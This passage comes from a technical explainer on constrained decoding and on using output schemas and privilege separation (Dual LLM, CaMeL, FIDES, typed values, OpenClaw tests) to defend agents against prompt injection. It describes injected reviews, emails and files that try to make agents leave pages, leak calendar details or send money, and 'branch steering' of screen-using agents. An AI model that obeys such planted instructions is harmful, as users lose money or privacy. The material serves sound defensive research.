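A lower rate is still worth having because it forces attackers to make more attempts, which cost money and show up in logs. A rate of 1% may be good enough for a tool that ranks CVs for a human to read, where a failure wastes an interview. But if an assistant has access to a bank account, an attacker needs to succeed only once, so the developer needs a rule that holds whatever the model outputs, enforced in ordinary software. That software can keep untrusted text away from the model that chooses the actions, or restrict which tokens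 the model may produce.

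## How constrained decoding forces output to fit a grammar

A language model gives each possible next token a probability, and ordinary software then picks one. Constrained decoding adds a step before the pick that sets to zero the probability of every token that would break a given grammar. This step requires no change to the model, and nothing in the prompt can switch it off.

Most developers write the rules as a schema. The usual language is JSON Schema, which describes the permitted contents of JSON, a common text format for data with named fields. A schema for sorting hotel reviews might look like this:

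```
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": { "sentiment": { "enum": ["positive", "negative"] } },
  "required": ["sentiment"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

The word enum introduces a list of permitted values. The last two rules make the sentiment field compulsory and forbid any others.

### From schema to token mask

An engine is the software that enforces a schema. It first translates the schema into a grammar, which in the same notation as the toy WHERE clause looks roughly like this:

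```
answer  ::=  { "sentiment" : label }
label   ::=  "positive"  |  "negative"
```

It then compiles the grammar into an automaton, which is a set of states with rules for moving between them. Each character of the output moves the automaton to a new state, and a character with no move from the current state is an error. After `{"sentiment":"`, for instance, the only valid next characters are p and n. This schema needs only a finite number of states, but a grammar with unlimited nesting needs a pushdown automaton, which also has a stack to record each open bracket until the matching one arrives.

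The engine and the model then work in a loop:

```
repeat
    p      = model's probabilities, given the prompt and the output so far
    m      = token mask for the current state
    p'     = p × m, rescaled to add up to 1
    token  = random choice according to p'
    output = output + token
    state  = state reached after that token
until the token is the end marker
```

The mask m contains a 1 for each token that the grammar allows next and a 0 for each one it blocks. A token is allowed if the output could still become valid after it. More exactly, if x is the output so far and L is the set of valid outputs, m(v) = 1 when there is some text y, possibly empty, such that xvy belongs to L. The end marker is allowed only if x already belongs to L. The new probability of token v is

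p′(v) = p(v) m(v) / Σ p(u) m(u),

where the sum runs over every token u in the vocabulary.

Any finished output must fit the grammar, because each step leaves a text that can still be completed and the loop can end only when the text is complete. But *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) points out that this doesn't guarantee the output will finish. If the model reaches its length limit in the middle of a string, the application receives only the beginning of a valid answer.

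### A valid answer that the model didn't favour

Suppose a guest's review praises the breakfast and complains about the noise. The output has reached the label, and for simplicity each label is a single token:

| | unclear | positive | negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's probability, p | 0.70 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| Mask, m | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| After masking, p′ | 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

The two permitted labels had a combined probability of 0.30, so the software divides each one's probability by 0.30. The application then receives "positive" or "negative" in valid JSON. The output doesn't show that the model's most probable answer was "unclear". An engine could report the 0.30 to warn the developer that the mask had removed most of the probability, but the JSON has no field for it.

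*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes such cases as rare for well-trained models with well-designed schemas. That is plausible, but this schema is badly designed because it has no label for a mixed review. Adding "unclear" to the list fixes it, but the developer has to think of the missing answer in advance because the engine can't distinguish a sensible answer outside the list from a mistake.

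### Tokens that cross grammar symbols

The single-token labels hid a difficulty, which is that a model's tokens don't line up with the symbols of a grammar. Moskal, Nori and colleagues, in *LLGuidance*, give this piece of JSON as an example:

```
{"question":"THE ULTIMATE","answer":42}
```

The vocabulary of Meta's Llama models divides it into twelve tokens:

```
{"  question  ":"  THE  U  LT  IMATE  ","  answer  ":  42  }
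```

The token `":"` contains the end of one string, a colon and the start of another string, while the word ULTIMATE takes three tokens. An engine that allowed at most one grammar symbol per token would block `":"` and make the model produce the same three characters as separate tokens, which is rare in training data. *Guiding LLMs The Right Way* (2024) found that this kind of mismatch between tokens and grammar symbols can significantly reduce accuracy.

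The engine therefore has to check the characters of each whole token against the grammar. Running the parser on every token at every step would take a lot of computation, because Llama 3 has about 128,000 tokens and Google's Gemma 3 has 262,000. The main engines reduce this work in different ways.

Outlines, a library from 2023, turns a schema into a finite automaton and lists the allowed tokens for each state in advance. During generation it only has to look up the list for the current state. This suits flat schemas, but a finite automaton can't represent unlimited nesting.

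XGrammar uses a pushdown automaton. For each state, it sorts tokens into those that are always valid, those that are never valid, and those whose validity depends on the stack. Inside a string, for example, an ordinary word is always valid. A token made of two closing brackets is valid only if two brackets are open, so XGrammar checks it during generation. Most tokens don't depend on the stack, so XGrammar computes their part of the mask before generation.

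llguidance, the engine that Moskal and colleagues describe, prepares much less in advance and relies on fast checks. It arranges the vocabulary as a tree in which tokens with the same beginning share a branch. Suppose the grammar allows only digits and the vocabulary is

```
a  ab  an  and  ant  1  10  103  108  1e  1e1  1e2
```

The engine tests the letter a, which fails, and discards all five tokens that start with it. It accepts 1, 10, 103 and 108, then finds that an e can't follow the 1, which rules out the last three tokens. It has then checked all twelve tokens with six tests. llguidance also splits the work between a lexer and a parser, as databases do. The lexer is fast and handles nearly everything, so the slower parser is used in at most 1% of the checks.

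Park, Zhou and D'Antoni (2025), in *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding*, compute in advance how tokens and grammar symbols overlap. Their tool, GreatGramma, builds a table of the symbol sequences that each token could produce from each state of the lexer. They illustrate it with a language that has two symbols: B is an a followed by one or more b's, and C is an a followed by one or more c's. A valid text alternates between them, starting with B. If the output so far is `ab`, the table gives this mask for a vocabulary of six tokens:

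| Next token | Sequence of symbols, including the unfinished B | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|
| a | B, then B or C | yes |
| b | B | yes |
| c | none | no |
| ab | B, B | no |
| ac | B, C | yes |
| aba | B, B, then B or C | no |

The token `a` is allowed because a `c` could still follow and make the new symbol a `C`. Many tokens in a real vocabulary produce the same sequence, so the parser checks far fewer sequences than there are tokens.

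### How fast the engines are

An engine can do its work before generation starts or during it. Park and colleagues measured both costs with large grammars for programming languages. For a simplified Python grammar and Llama 3's vocabulary, the times were:

| Engine | Preparation | Per token |
|---|---|---|
| Outlines | 4.9 seconds | 13.2 seconds |
| SynCode | 46 minutes | 71 milliseconds |
| GreatGramma | 2.8 minutes | 30 milliseconds |

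Outlines was slow here because it checks each token during generation when using this kind of grammar. SynCode, an earlier research tool, also blocked some tokens that were valid in the Go grammar. The tested version of XGrammar failed on all three languages.

JSON schemas are usually much easier. Moskal and colleagues report that llguidance starts in about two milliseconds and computes a mask in about 50 microseconds on average. The engine runs on the CPU while the model runs on a GPU, so the constraint causes almost no delay if the mask is ready before the model finishes. The engine has between 0.1 and 10 milliseconds per token, depending on the model and the number of simultaneous requests.

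A constraint can speed up generation. After an opening brace, the sentiment schema permits only one field name, so an engine can add the name without having the model generate it. *JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) tested Guidance, a library that uses this shortcut and now includes llguidance, on schemas for tool calls. The median time per token fell from 15.4 milliseconds without any constraint to 6.4 with Guidance.

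Agents create a harder problem, because each request may offer the model a different set of tools and so need a new grammar. The model may also write ordinary prose before it calls a tool, and the name of the tool determines which schema applies to the rest of the call. *XGrammar-2* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reuses parts of grammars compiled for earlier requests and compiles many states only when the output reaches them. This cut compilation time from more than a second to about ten milliseconds in the paper's test. Complete answers took at most 6% longer than without constraints.

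In the same study, llguidance took about 250 microseconds per token with one format for tool calls and over 1,000 with another, compared with the 50 its developers report for JSON schemas. Each engine's developers chose their own workloads, so neither result shows which engine is faster in general.

*Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to obtain the whole mask from a single check of the parser's stack, so the time needed no longer grows with the vocabulary. The engine computed masks up to 700 times faster than competing engines for programming languages and up to 30 times faster for JSON. Complex grammars still need a lot of preparation, but developers can share the results. For most applications, speed is no longer a reason to avoid constrained decoding.

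### Which schemas they can enforce

An engine can be fast and still not enforce the whole schema. Geng and colleagues collected 9,558 schemas from real software and tested six engines on most of them. They counted a schema as covered if the engine accepted it and the model's output then complied with it. These are the results for tool calls, which tend to have simple schemas, and for schemas of 100 to 500 fields from the code-sharing site GitHub:

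| Engine | Tool calls | Large schemas |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 13% |
| Guidance | 96% | 41% |
| llama.cpp | 95% | 39% |
| XGrammar | 93% | 28% |
| Outlines | 95% | 3% |
| OpenAI | 89% | 9% |

OpenAI's service accepted only 9% of the large schemas, but every output complied. Guidance accepted 60%, and about two-thirds of those gave a compliant output. OpenAI's figures aren't strictly comparable with those for the open-source engines, which ran with a small Llama model and a time limit, while OpenAI's ran with its own model. The figures date from January 2025, and by May OpenAI had switched to llguidance, which supports more of JSON Schema.

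An engine can also accept a schema and then fail to enforce one of its rules. Geng and colleagues looked for this with JSON Schema's official test suite, which has 45 categories of rules. XGrammar let through at least one invalid output in 38 categories, and Guidance in only one. On the other hand, Guidance refused to compile at least one schema in 25 categories, compared with three for XGrammar. Refusing is safer, because the developer finds out before relying on a rule that the engine ignores. (Several of these researchers work on Guidance, although the test suite isn't theirs.)

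Coverage has improved since then but is still incomplete. In *STAGE* (2026), XGrammar compiled 798 of 851 schemas. The other 53 used rules it didn't support, such as one that forbids duplicates in a list. *ExtractBench* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each support only part of JSON Schema in their constrained modes.

The evidence on accuracy is mixed. Geng and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B three reasoning tasks with a simple schema that put the reasoning field before the answer field. The best engine raised scores by 3.3 to 3.7 percentage points. In *STAGE*, the grammar raised the share of a small Qwen model's outputs that fitted their schemas from 92.1% to 95.2%, but lowered the accuracy of the values in those outputs from 69.1% to 66.9%. *ExtractBench* also found that constraints can reduce accuracy, and it advises against relying on them alone for large or deeply nested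 schemas. The differences in the first two studies are small, so developers should test their own schema and model.

### Whole outputs at the wrong frequency

Masking can also make some valid outputs far too common. It preserved the model's relative preferences between the single-token labels, with "positive" one and a half times as likely as "negative" both before and after, but it may not do so for longer outputs. *Grammar-Aligned Decoding* (Park, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses a grammar that accepts 17 five-digit strings: 00000 and the 16 strings of zeros and ones that begin with 1.

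Suppose a model gives 0 and 1 equal probability at every position. The 17 valid strings are then equally likely, so 00000 should make up one in 17 valid outputs. In *The Parser Already Knows*, Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026) calculate that masking produces it half the time. Both digits are permitted at the start, so each keeps its probability of 1/2. Once the output begins with 0, the mask allows only more zeros.

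Constrained decoding can spoil an otherwise good answer. When Park and colleagues asked a Mixtral model for a binary string ending in 1, it succeeded about 90% of the time. When they enforced a grammar, it succeeded 30% of the time, because the mask often forced the output to be 00000.

The error comes from treating all permitted tokens alike, however unlikely the model is to complete a valid output after them. Let c(xv) be the probability that the model, without a mask, would produce a valid output after x and v. To keep the model's relative preferences among valid outputs, the next-token probabilities must be proportional to

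p(v) c(xv)

instead of p(v) m(v). The mask in effect rounds every c above zero up to 1. In the example, c is 1/16 after an initial 0, because the model would have to produce four more zeros by chance, and 1 after an initial 1. The correct probabilities for the first digit are therefore 1/17 and 16/17.

Grammar-aligned decoding attempts to sample from these corrected probabilities. Calculating c exactly would require the probabilities of all possible continuations, which is infeasible for a real model. ASAp, an algorithm by Park and colleagues, starts with ordinary masking. After each output, it calculates how much probability the mask removed along the way and lowers its estimates of c to match. Park and colleagues prove that the estimates converge to the correct values, but *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) notes that this can take thousands of outputs. Özgü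 and colleagues waited about 84 minutes for ASAp to produce one output with a full SQL grammar.

Their own method, SHIM, trains a small program to estimate c from the states of the lexer and parser and the candidate token. Training uses 1,000 unconstrained outputs per grammar and takes a few minutes. With Mistral 7B, an old, small model, one version of SHIM came closer to the correct distribution than plain masking did on 12 of 14 small grammars, at about the same speed. Results on four SQL queries were less consistent, and masking remained the best method for one of them. *GrammarRL* (2026) instead trains the model with the mask in place, so that it learns to avoid beginnings that lead to poor valid outputs.

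None of these methods would recover the answer "unclear" for the hotel review, because they correct the proportions among valid outputs and "unclear" isn't one. The values 0.60 and 0.40 were already right for a grammar with those two labels, so the only remedy is a schema that allows "unclear".

### Templates and schemas compared

A schema resembles the template of a prepared statement in several ways, but it comes at a different point in the process:

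| | Prepared statement | Constrained decoding |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's fixed text | Template | Schema |
| Software that enforces it | Database server | Engine |
| Source of the variable parts | Bound parameters | The model, after processing the whole prompt |
| Guarantee | The query keeps the template's structure | A finished output fits the grammar |
| No guarantee | The values are true or authorised | The output is true or the model's favoured answer |

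Unlike a template, which constrains where input may go, a schema constrains only the model's output. It applies after the model has computed its probabilities, so the review can still affect every one of them.

Even so, the two guarantees hold for a similar reason. A database server parses the template without using the data. An engine computes each mask from the grammar and the output so far, and it never looks at the prompt. If L(G) is the set of outputs that grammar G allows, then for any instructions T and data d,

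output(T, d) ∈ L(G),

provided that the engine is correct and the output is finished. No review, however strange, can add a third label to the sentiment field.

But this is weaker than the guarantee for a prepared statement, structure(T, d) = structure(T, d′), which allows only one tree where a grammar may allow many. Suppose a schema for a shop's assistant permits either a reply to the customer or a refund. The text of the customer's email can then change the structure of the output from a reply to a refund. In the earlier example of a bank's web page, a customer's choice of currency also selected between two structures, but the programmer had written the rule for that selection, whereas nobody can state the rule behind the model's selection in the shop.

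*Decode-Time Grammars* offers a way to measure how much freedom a grammar leaves. If the mask allows |Mₜ| tokens at step t, the total freedom in bits is

Σ log₂ |Mₜ|.

If each label is a single token and everything else is fixed, the sentiment schema leaves the model one choice between two options, or one bit. A free-text field that accepted any of 128,000 tokens would leave about 17 bits per token, or 1,700 over a hundred tokens. Both outputs would be valid JSON, but the free-text field could contain almost any text.

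The grammar keeps free text inside its field. In JSON, a quote mark within a string needs a backslash before it, and a quote mark without one ends the string. If the model ends the string early, it can continue only with something the schema allows at that point. When the application parses the JSON, however, it removes these backslashes, so the resulting text can contain unescaped quote marks. The application should therefore bind that text as a parameter in any SQL query, just as it would bind text from a visitor.

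Prepared statements also depend on a single parser to decide the structure, while constrained decoding usually involves two. The engine parses the output as the model generates it, and the application parses the result. If the engine ignores one of the schema's rules, the application may receive a value that its programmer ruled out. The application can guard against this by checking the finished output against the schema with an independent validator, although that check can't show whether the review was positive.

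## Schemas written by the developer as a barrier to injected instructions

A schema on a model's output can't stop an email from influencing that output, but the influence does less harm if the model that reads the email can't take actions. A developer can therefore split the work between two models and put the schema between them, so that the model that can act receives only values of a kind the developer chose.

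### Two models and a controller

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed dividing the work between two models. A privileged model takes the user's requests and can use tools, for instance to send email. A quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools, and Willison assumes it could "go rogue at any moment". An ordinary program, the controller, carries out the privileged model's actions and moves data between the two.

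Suppose the user wants a summary of the latest email. The privileged model asks for these steps:

```
$VAR1 = fetch the latest email
$VAR2 = quarantined model: "Summarise this: $VAR1"
show the user: "Your latest email, summarised: $VAR2"
```

The controller fetches the email and stores it under the name $VAR1. It replaces the name with the email's text only when it calls the quarantined model. It then stores the summary as $VAR2 and tells the privileged model that the summary is ready. The user reads the summary, but the privileged model never sees it.

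These names work like $1 and $2 in the login template. The privileged model writes the fixed text, and the controller fills in the values afterwards. With a single model, the probability of each next token was P(w | T, d), which always depended on the data d. For the privileged model it is P(w | T), where T is the developer's instructions and the user's request. This probability doesn't depend on the email, just as the query's structure didn't depend on the password in structure(T, d) = parse(T). This holds even for a model that obeys every instruction it reads, because the attacker's instruction is not in its prompt.

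Willison called his own solution "pretty bad". It makes an assistant much more complicated, and one mistake that lets outside text into the privileged model's prompt undoes the protection. It also assumes that the user's input is safe, which is false if someone has persuaded the user to paste in a stranger's text.

The privileged model also can't base a decision on the email's contents. It can't file invoices in one folder and complaints in another, because it doesn't receive the text. Willison allowed one exception, for when the quarantined model sorts text into a fixed set of categories. The controller can then check that the answer is one of them and pass it to the privileged model.

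### A correct plan with the wrong address

A user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and the meeting notes contain both Bob's address and the document's name. The privileged model plans the right steps, and no text in the notes can change them. But the quarantined model has to find the address, and anyone who can write in the notes can try to make it return a different one. If that works, the document goes to a stranger. The credit card page had the same problem even though every value was bound.

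Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues described this gap in 2025 in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, a paper from Google DeepMind, and proposed a system called CaMeL to close it. In CaMeL the privileged model writes a complete program from the user's request before any untrusted text arrives. For a reminder to Bob, whose address is in the user's last email, the program might look like this, adapted from an example by Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*:

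```
email   = get_last_email()
address = ask_quarantined("Find Bob's address", email, type=EmailAddress)
send_email(to=address, subject="Tomorrow", body="See you at the meeting")
```

The language is a restricted form of Python, which most models write well. CaMeL's own interpreter parses and runs the program, and labels each value with where it came from and who may read it. The address came from the email, so it has the email's label. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy, which might allow `send_email` only if the recipient is someone the user already trusts. If the policy doesn't allow the call, the interpreter can prompt the user.

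An ordinary assistant is a confused deputy because nobody can tell whose words led to an action. CaMeL's interpreter records the source of every value in the program. But someone has to write and maintain the security policies, and Willison worries about any system that expects ordinary users to do this. If the policies are too strict, users get so many approval requests that they click yes without reading them.

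### How much CaMeL can still do

CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's simulated tasks, against 84% for an undefended system, according to *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026). Later tests by Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, were less favourable. They ran CaMeL three times on each of AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks. With its policies switched off, CaMeL succeeded in 67% of runs with one model and 71% with another. With the policies on, the success rate was 37.5% for both models.

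*Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) reports a steeper fall on 21 tasks set in the messaging program Slack. Four recent models each completed 13 to 17 tasks without policies, but only 4 to 6 with policies. In *SecureClaw* (2026), an adapted version of CaMeL completed 29 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks, and none of 629 attacks succeeded.

These tests used different models and adaptations of the code, so they don't refute the original figure. Documentation may also matter, because an ordinary agent can look at a tool's output and work out its format, while CaMeL's program has to process the output before the privileged model has seen any. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) notes that AgentDojo's tool descriptions don't specify this format, and that CaMeL needed descriptions that did in both the original evaluation and the new one.

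Performance fell when researchers switched the policies on and changed nothing else, so documentation can't explain the drop. Garby and colleagues blame the strictness of the policies, which make many tasks impossible. For example, if a user asks the assistant to pay a bill stored in a file, the amount and recipient both come from text that the policy treats as untrusted.

To see what the policies add, Garby and colleagues sorted 144 pairings of a task and an attack into two groups. In 97 of them, the attack needs a tool that the user's task would never involve. For example, the attacker wants to send money, but the user only asked for a summary of recent payments. The program has no step for sending money, so the attack fails even without a policy. In the other 47, the program already uses the tool the attack needs, and only a check on the values can reliably stop the attack.

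Five attacks succeeded in 622 completed trials with the policies off, and none succeeded in 588 with them on. The policies therefore stopped a handful of attacks but reduced the number of tasks CaMeL completed by almost half. However, AgentDojo's attacks are fixed in advance, whereas an attacker who knew that the steps couldn't change would concentrate on the values.

Two of the five successes were in the group that should have been safe without policies. The user had asked the assistant to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The privileged model wrote a loop that read each instruction and called the matching tool. Although the model wrote this program before any untrusted text arrived, the program let the file's author call any tool. A database programmer can make the same mistake by binding a value correctly and then passing it to a function that runs its argument as SQL.

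CaMeL's record of where values came from also has gaps. It labels a variable when the program assigns to it, but a variable the program leaves unchanged can also reveal which branch the program took. Garby and colleagues therefore designed a small language in which every value carries a label, and used the Lean proof checker to prove that untrusted data can't influence trusted results unless the program explicitly permits it.

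Their own agent, with its checks always on, completed 65% to 75% of the banking runs, depending on the model. The attack succeeded in two of 1,296 runs. In both, the user had asked the agent to pay whatever a file said, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. CaMeL's designers had encountered the same case and placed it outside the attacks they were trying to prevent. When the user lets a file determine the payment, labelling the file as untrusted doesn't establish whether the bill is real.

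### Values that can't hold an instruction

CaMeL's program can branch on a value from the quarantined model, but the privileged model has to plan both branches without seeing the text. That is difficult if the task is to fix a bug that a stranger has described. Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, let the privileged model see some of the quarantined model's answers, provided they belong to one of four types:

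| Type | Permitted values |
|---|---|
| Integer | Whole numbers |
| Float | Numbers with a fractional part |
| Boolean | True or false |
| Choice | One of a finite list of strings that the developer has vetted |

The quarantined model may return several such values together in an object or array, and the model provider's structured-output feature enforces the schema. Free text stays in a variable that the privileged model can pass on but can't read, as in Willison's design.

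Jacob and colleagues argue that an instruction needs free text, which none of these types allows. They also cap the length of arrays, because a long enough series of small values could encode a message. An integer with no upper limit could also encode a long message, so a careful developer would give each number a range.

Their shopping agent shows how this works. A user asks for a product with certain features, and the agent searches a simulated shop, opens product pages and buys something. Any customer can write a review, so an attacker can add a line to one telling the agent to leave the page. In the protected version, the quarantined model reads each review and returns two integers from 0 to 10:

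```
{ "review_support": 9, "review_relevance": 8 }
```

The first number measures how strongly the review favours the product. The second measures whether the review is coherent and about the right product. Ordinary code takes the median of each number across all the reviews, and the privileged model receives the two medians and a count of the reviews.

Suppose four honest reviews get support scores of 7, 8, 8 and 9, and an attacker writes a fifth. Even if the attacker fully controls the quarantined model while it reads that review, the lowest score the model can return is 0. The median would still be 8, although the average would fall from 8 to 6.4. The attacker's instruction to leave the page never reaches the model that could act on it.

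The experiment treats only the reviews as untrusted, so the rest of the product page, including the description, reaches the privileged model as ordinary text. In a marketplace where anyone can sell, the developer would have to convert the descriptions too.

### Counting the attacker's choices

If H is the set of answers that the schema allows, the privileged model's next-token probabilities are

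P(w | T, h), with h in H.

The data can affect them only by changing which h the privileged model receives, so each answer carries at most log₂ |H| bits. Each review allows 11 × 11 = 121 pairs of scores, or about 6.9 bits, and the medians carry less. A free-text field allowed about 17 bits per token. If H is small, a developer can also test the privileged model on every possible answer, which is impossible with free text.

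*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) includes this capacity in a value's label. Its system, FIDES, uses constrained decoding to make the quarantined model's output fit a schema, and ranks a boolean lowest, then a choice from a list, then free text. A policy can then let an untrusted boolean affect an important action, because it carries only one bit, while refusing an untrusted string. With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every injection in AgentDojo, but Garby and colleagues point out that the evaluation did not use this option for small types.

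*L3M* (2026) applies the same idea to an agent that sorts bug reports. A quarantined model reads a report and chooses one of three fixed answers to a single question, whether the report describes a fault in the parser. Each call can therefore pass on at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits of information, provided that its timing and any failures reveal nothing more.

The bits add up across calls, so ten such calls allow 3¹⁰ = 59,049 different series of answers. The number of bits measures only how many outcomes an attacker can choose between, not how bad those outcomes are. If the question is whether to approve a refund, an attacker needs only one bit to get it approved.

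### Three agents with and without the barrier

Jacob and colleagues built an ordinary version and a protected version of three agents. The shopping and calendar agents used GPT-4o, an older model, while the bug-fixing agent used GPT-5.2:

| Agent | Tasks completed, ordinary | Tasks completed, protected | Attacks succeeding, ordinary | Attacks succeeding, protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
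| Calendar | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Bug fixing | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

The researchers used one fixed injection for each agent, so the zeros alone would be weak evidence. They follow from the design, and the tests mainly confirm that the code implements it. The differences in completed tasks are more informative. The protected agent completed three more of the 500 shopping tasks and one more of the 100 calendar tasks than the unprotected agent, so the barrier did not measurably reduce task completion in either.

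The calendar agent arranges a meeting by email. The quarantined model turns the other person's emails into a list of time slots, chosen from a fixed set, and the privileged model compares the slots with the user's calendar. The attacker asked by email for private details of the user's other events. In the protected version, a separate model drafts the replies, and neither it nor the privileged model has read the emails.

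The meeting's description is free text from the emails, so it is held in a variable that the privileged model can't read. The agent then writes it into the calendar, which the privileged model can access. The description must stay hidden from that model on the next request, or the design is open to the equivalent of second-order SQL injection. In the experiment, the agent arranged one meeting at a time, so the results could not show whether the description stayed hidden.

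Bug fixing was the only case with a clear drawback. The agents worked on 180 real problems from public software projects. The quarantined model read each report, explored a copy of the code and returned the kind of bug, from a list of about fifty, and the numbers identifying suspicious files and lines. A planning model received these values and a clean copy of the code, but not the report, and wrote three possible fixes in prose. A quarantined judge with access to the report compared these plans and returned only the number of the best one.

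Even with this arrangement, the protected agent solved about a third fewer problems. Jacob and colleagues explain that the wording of a bug report often matters to the repair. A reporter might write that dates before 1900 come out a day late, but the schema can record only a calculation error near line 240. They also found the schema hard to design and needed considerable testing to settle on one.

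### JSON formatting and isolation in OpenClaw

A developer might use only one of the two measures. Cheng and Tsao (2026), in *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw*, tested each separately on OpenClaw, an open-source agent platform. Their full design has a reader, which summarises emails but can't send any, and an actor, which can send email but sees only the reader's summary. The summary is in JSON, with fields for the sender, the subject, a summary of the body and any action items.

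The attacks came from a public competition in which people tried to make an email assistant send unauthorised messages. Out of 461,640 submissions, Cheng and Tsao extracted 22,899 different attacks that had worked in the competition's first phase. They tried all of these on a single agent running GPT-5-mini with no added defence, and 649 succeeded. They then ran those 649 against three defences:

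| Defence | Successful attacks | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| JSON formatting, one agent | 92 | 14.18% |
| Two agents, no JSON | 2 | 0.31% |
| Two agents and JSON | 0 | 0% |

JSON formatting alone was by far the weakest defence because the single agent still read the original email and could still send messages. The format applied to the agent's summary and did not limit its use of the email tool. With two agents, the one that read the attack did not have that tool, so no wording in the attack could make it send a message.

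But the reader's summary could still carry the attack to the actor. The JSON fields hold free text, so Jacob and colleagues' rules would keep them away from a privileged model. Cheng and Tsao used a simple filter to record suspicious summaries without blocking them, and it detected injected content in 63.7% of the summaries in the full design. The actor didn't act on any of this content, but no rule prevented it from doing so. The result depended on how GPT-5-mini happened to respond.

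The experiment therefore gives good evidence for separating the tools, but hardly any about schemas of numbers and fixed choices. It also does not show that JSON adds anything once there are two agents, because the difference between two successes and none could easily be chance.

The choice of attacks also favours the defences. The single agent's failure rate on the 649 attacks is 100% because Cheng and Tsao selected the ones that beat it. Models respond with some randomness, so a few of those attacks might have failed on a second try even without a defence. Cheng and Tsao also report the two successes as 0.009% of all 22,899 attacks. This assumes that the 22,250 attacks that failed against one agent would all fail against two, which they didn't test. Some could succeed, because the actor might follow a request in the other agent's summary that it would have ignored in a stranger's email.

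Above all, the competitors wrote their attacks for a different assistant, so they had no reason to make an instruction survive a summary. Willison had warned in 2023 that a determined attacker might be able to do this. Cheng and Tsao acknowledge that they tested no attacks designed for their system. Zero successes in 649 attacks would normally suggest a true success rate below about 0.5%, but only for attacks of the same kind.

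### False scores and wrong branches

A false review can still mislead the shopping agent, even though the agent can't receive instructions from it. A competitor can write that a sound product broke on the first day, and the quarantined model, working correctly, will give it a low support score. Jacob and colleagues don't aim to prevent this kind of deception. The median limits the effect of one false review when there are several honest ones, but a competitor who writes a product's only review, or most of its reviews, can control the score.

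A prepared statement will store a false date of birth, just as a schema will accept a false value. But the database stores the date the customer typed, whereas a quarantined model has to judge the text, and an attacker can influence that judgement with an injected instruction as well as a plausible lie. The model might score a favourable review as 0, and the schema would accept that score because it checks only for an integer in the right range.

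False values do more damage when they select the next action. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. The privileged model writes the entire plan before any model sees the screen, so the plan has to cover whatever might appear. The plans averaged about 40 branches, compared with about four in AgentDojo. At each branch the quarantined side answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether the page is showing a cookie notice, and the interpreter follows the matching path. The system kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models without the restriction.

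An attacker can't add a step to such a plan, but a misleading image on a web page can produce a false answer. The agent then takes a path meant for another situation, which Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. CaMeL's policies are little help because sending an email has a clear meaning that a rule can refer to, while a click at a certain point on the screen could do almost anything. The researchers tried checking the answer against the page's underlying code and asking a second model. Both checks can make the attack harder, but neither is guaranteed to stop it.

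A developer can reduce the damage by asking narrower questions and by keeping the most harmful actions out of the branches. For example, a false score can waste the user's time if the agent is only allowed to shortlist products, and their money if it is also allowed to pay.

### Who wrote the list

Jacob and colleagues' argument that a choice from a list can't carry an instruction depends on someone having vetted every string in the list. The researchers wrote the list of bug types before any report arrived, so it meets this condition. An attacker can make the quarantined model pick "memory leak" for a bug unrelated to memory, but can't add an entry to the list.

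The file numbers are a less clear case. The quarantined model returns an integer, and ordinary code replaces it with the path of that file before the privileged model receives it. Whoever named the file wrote that path. This is safe in the experiment, where the attacker controls only the bug report. In a project that accepts files from strangers, an outsider could write one of the listed paths without changing the schema, much as attackers reached Drupal's templates through array keys.

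In CaMeL and FIDES, the privileged model writes the schema for each question it sends to the quarantined model. This is acceptable as long as the privileged model's prompt contains only trusted text, because an attacker could not then have influenced the schema. If untrusted text has entered the prompt, the engine will enforce the schema just as strictly, but an attacker may have chosen the options it allows.

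## Schemas written by an untrusted party

A choice from a fixed list can't carry an attacker's instruction if someone trustworthy wrote every option. But many services accept schemas from people they have no reason to trust, and the engine enforces these as strictly as a developer's own. An output can then fit its schema and still do harm, because the schema itself is harmful.

### Who writes the schema

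The developer of an application usually writes the schema for its answers, as in the hotel review example. But that developer is an outsider to the company that runs the model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google let customers send a schema with each request, and so does vLLM, an open-source program that organisations use to run models on their own servers. Customers may also pass on schemas that other people wrote, for instance if they run a service that lets the public design forms.

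Schemas also come from the operators of outside tools. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting language model applications to tools and data. When the MCP project released a new version in July 2026, developers were downloading its main software libraries nearly half a billion times a month.

An application that uses MCP first asks a tool's server what it offers. The server returns a definition of each tool, with a name, a description in ordinary language and an input schema for the values the tool needs. A route planner's definition might look like this:

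```
{
  "name": "find_route",
  "description": "Find and book a route between two places.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "from": { "type": "string" },
      "to":   { "type": "string" },
      "mode": { "enum": ["car", "train", "bicycle"] }
    },
    "required": ["from", "to", "mode"],
    "additionalProperties": false
  }
}
```

The application puts this definition into the model's prompt. If the model calls the tool, it writes a value for each field, and the application sends the values to the server.

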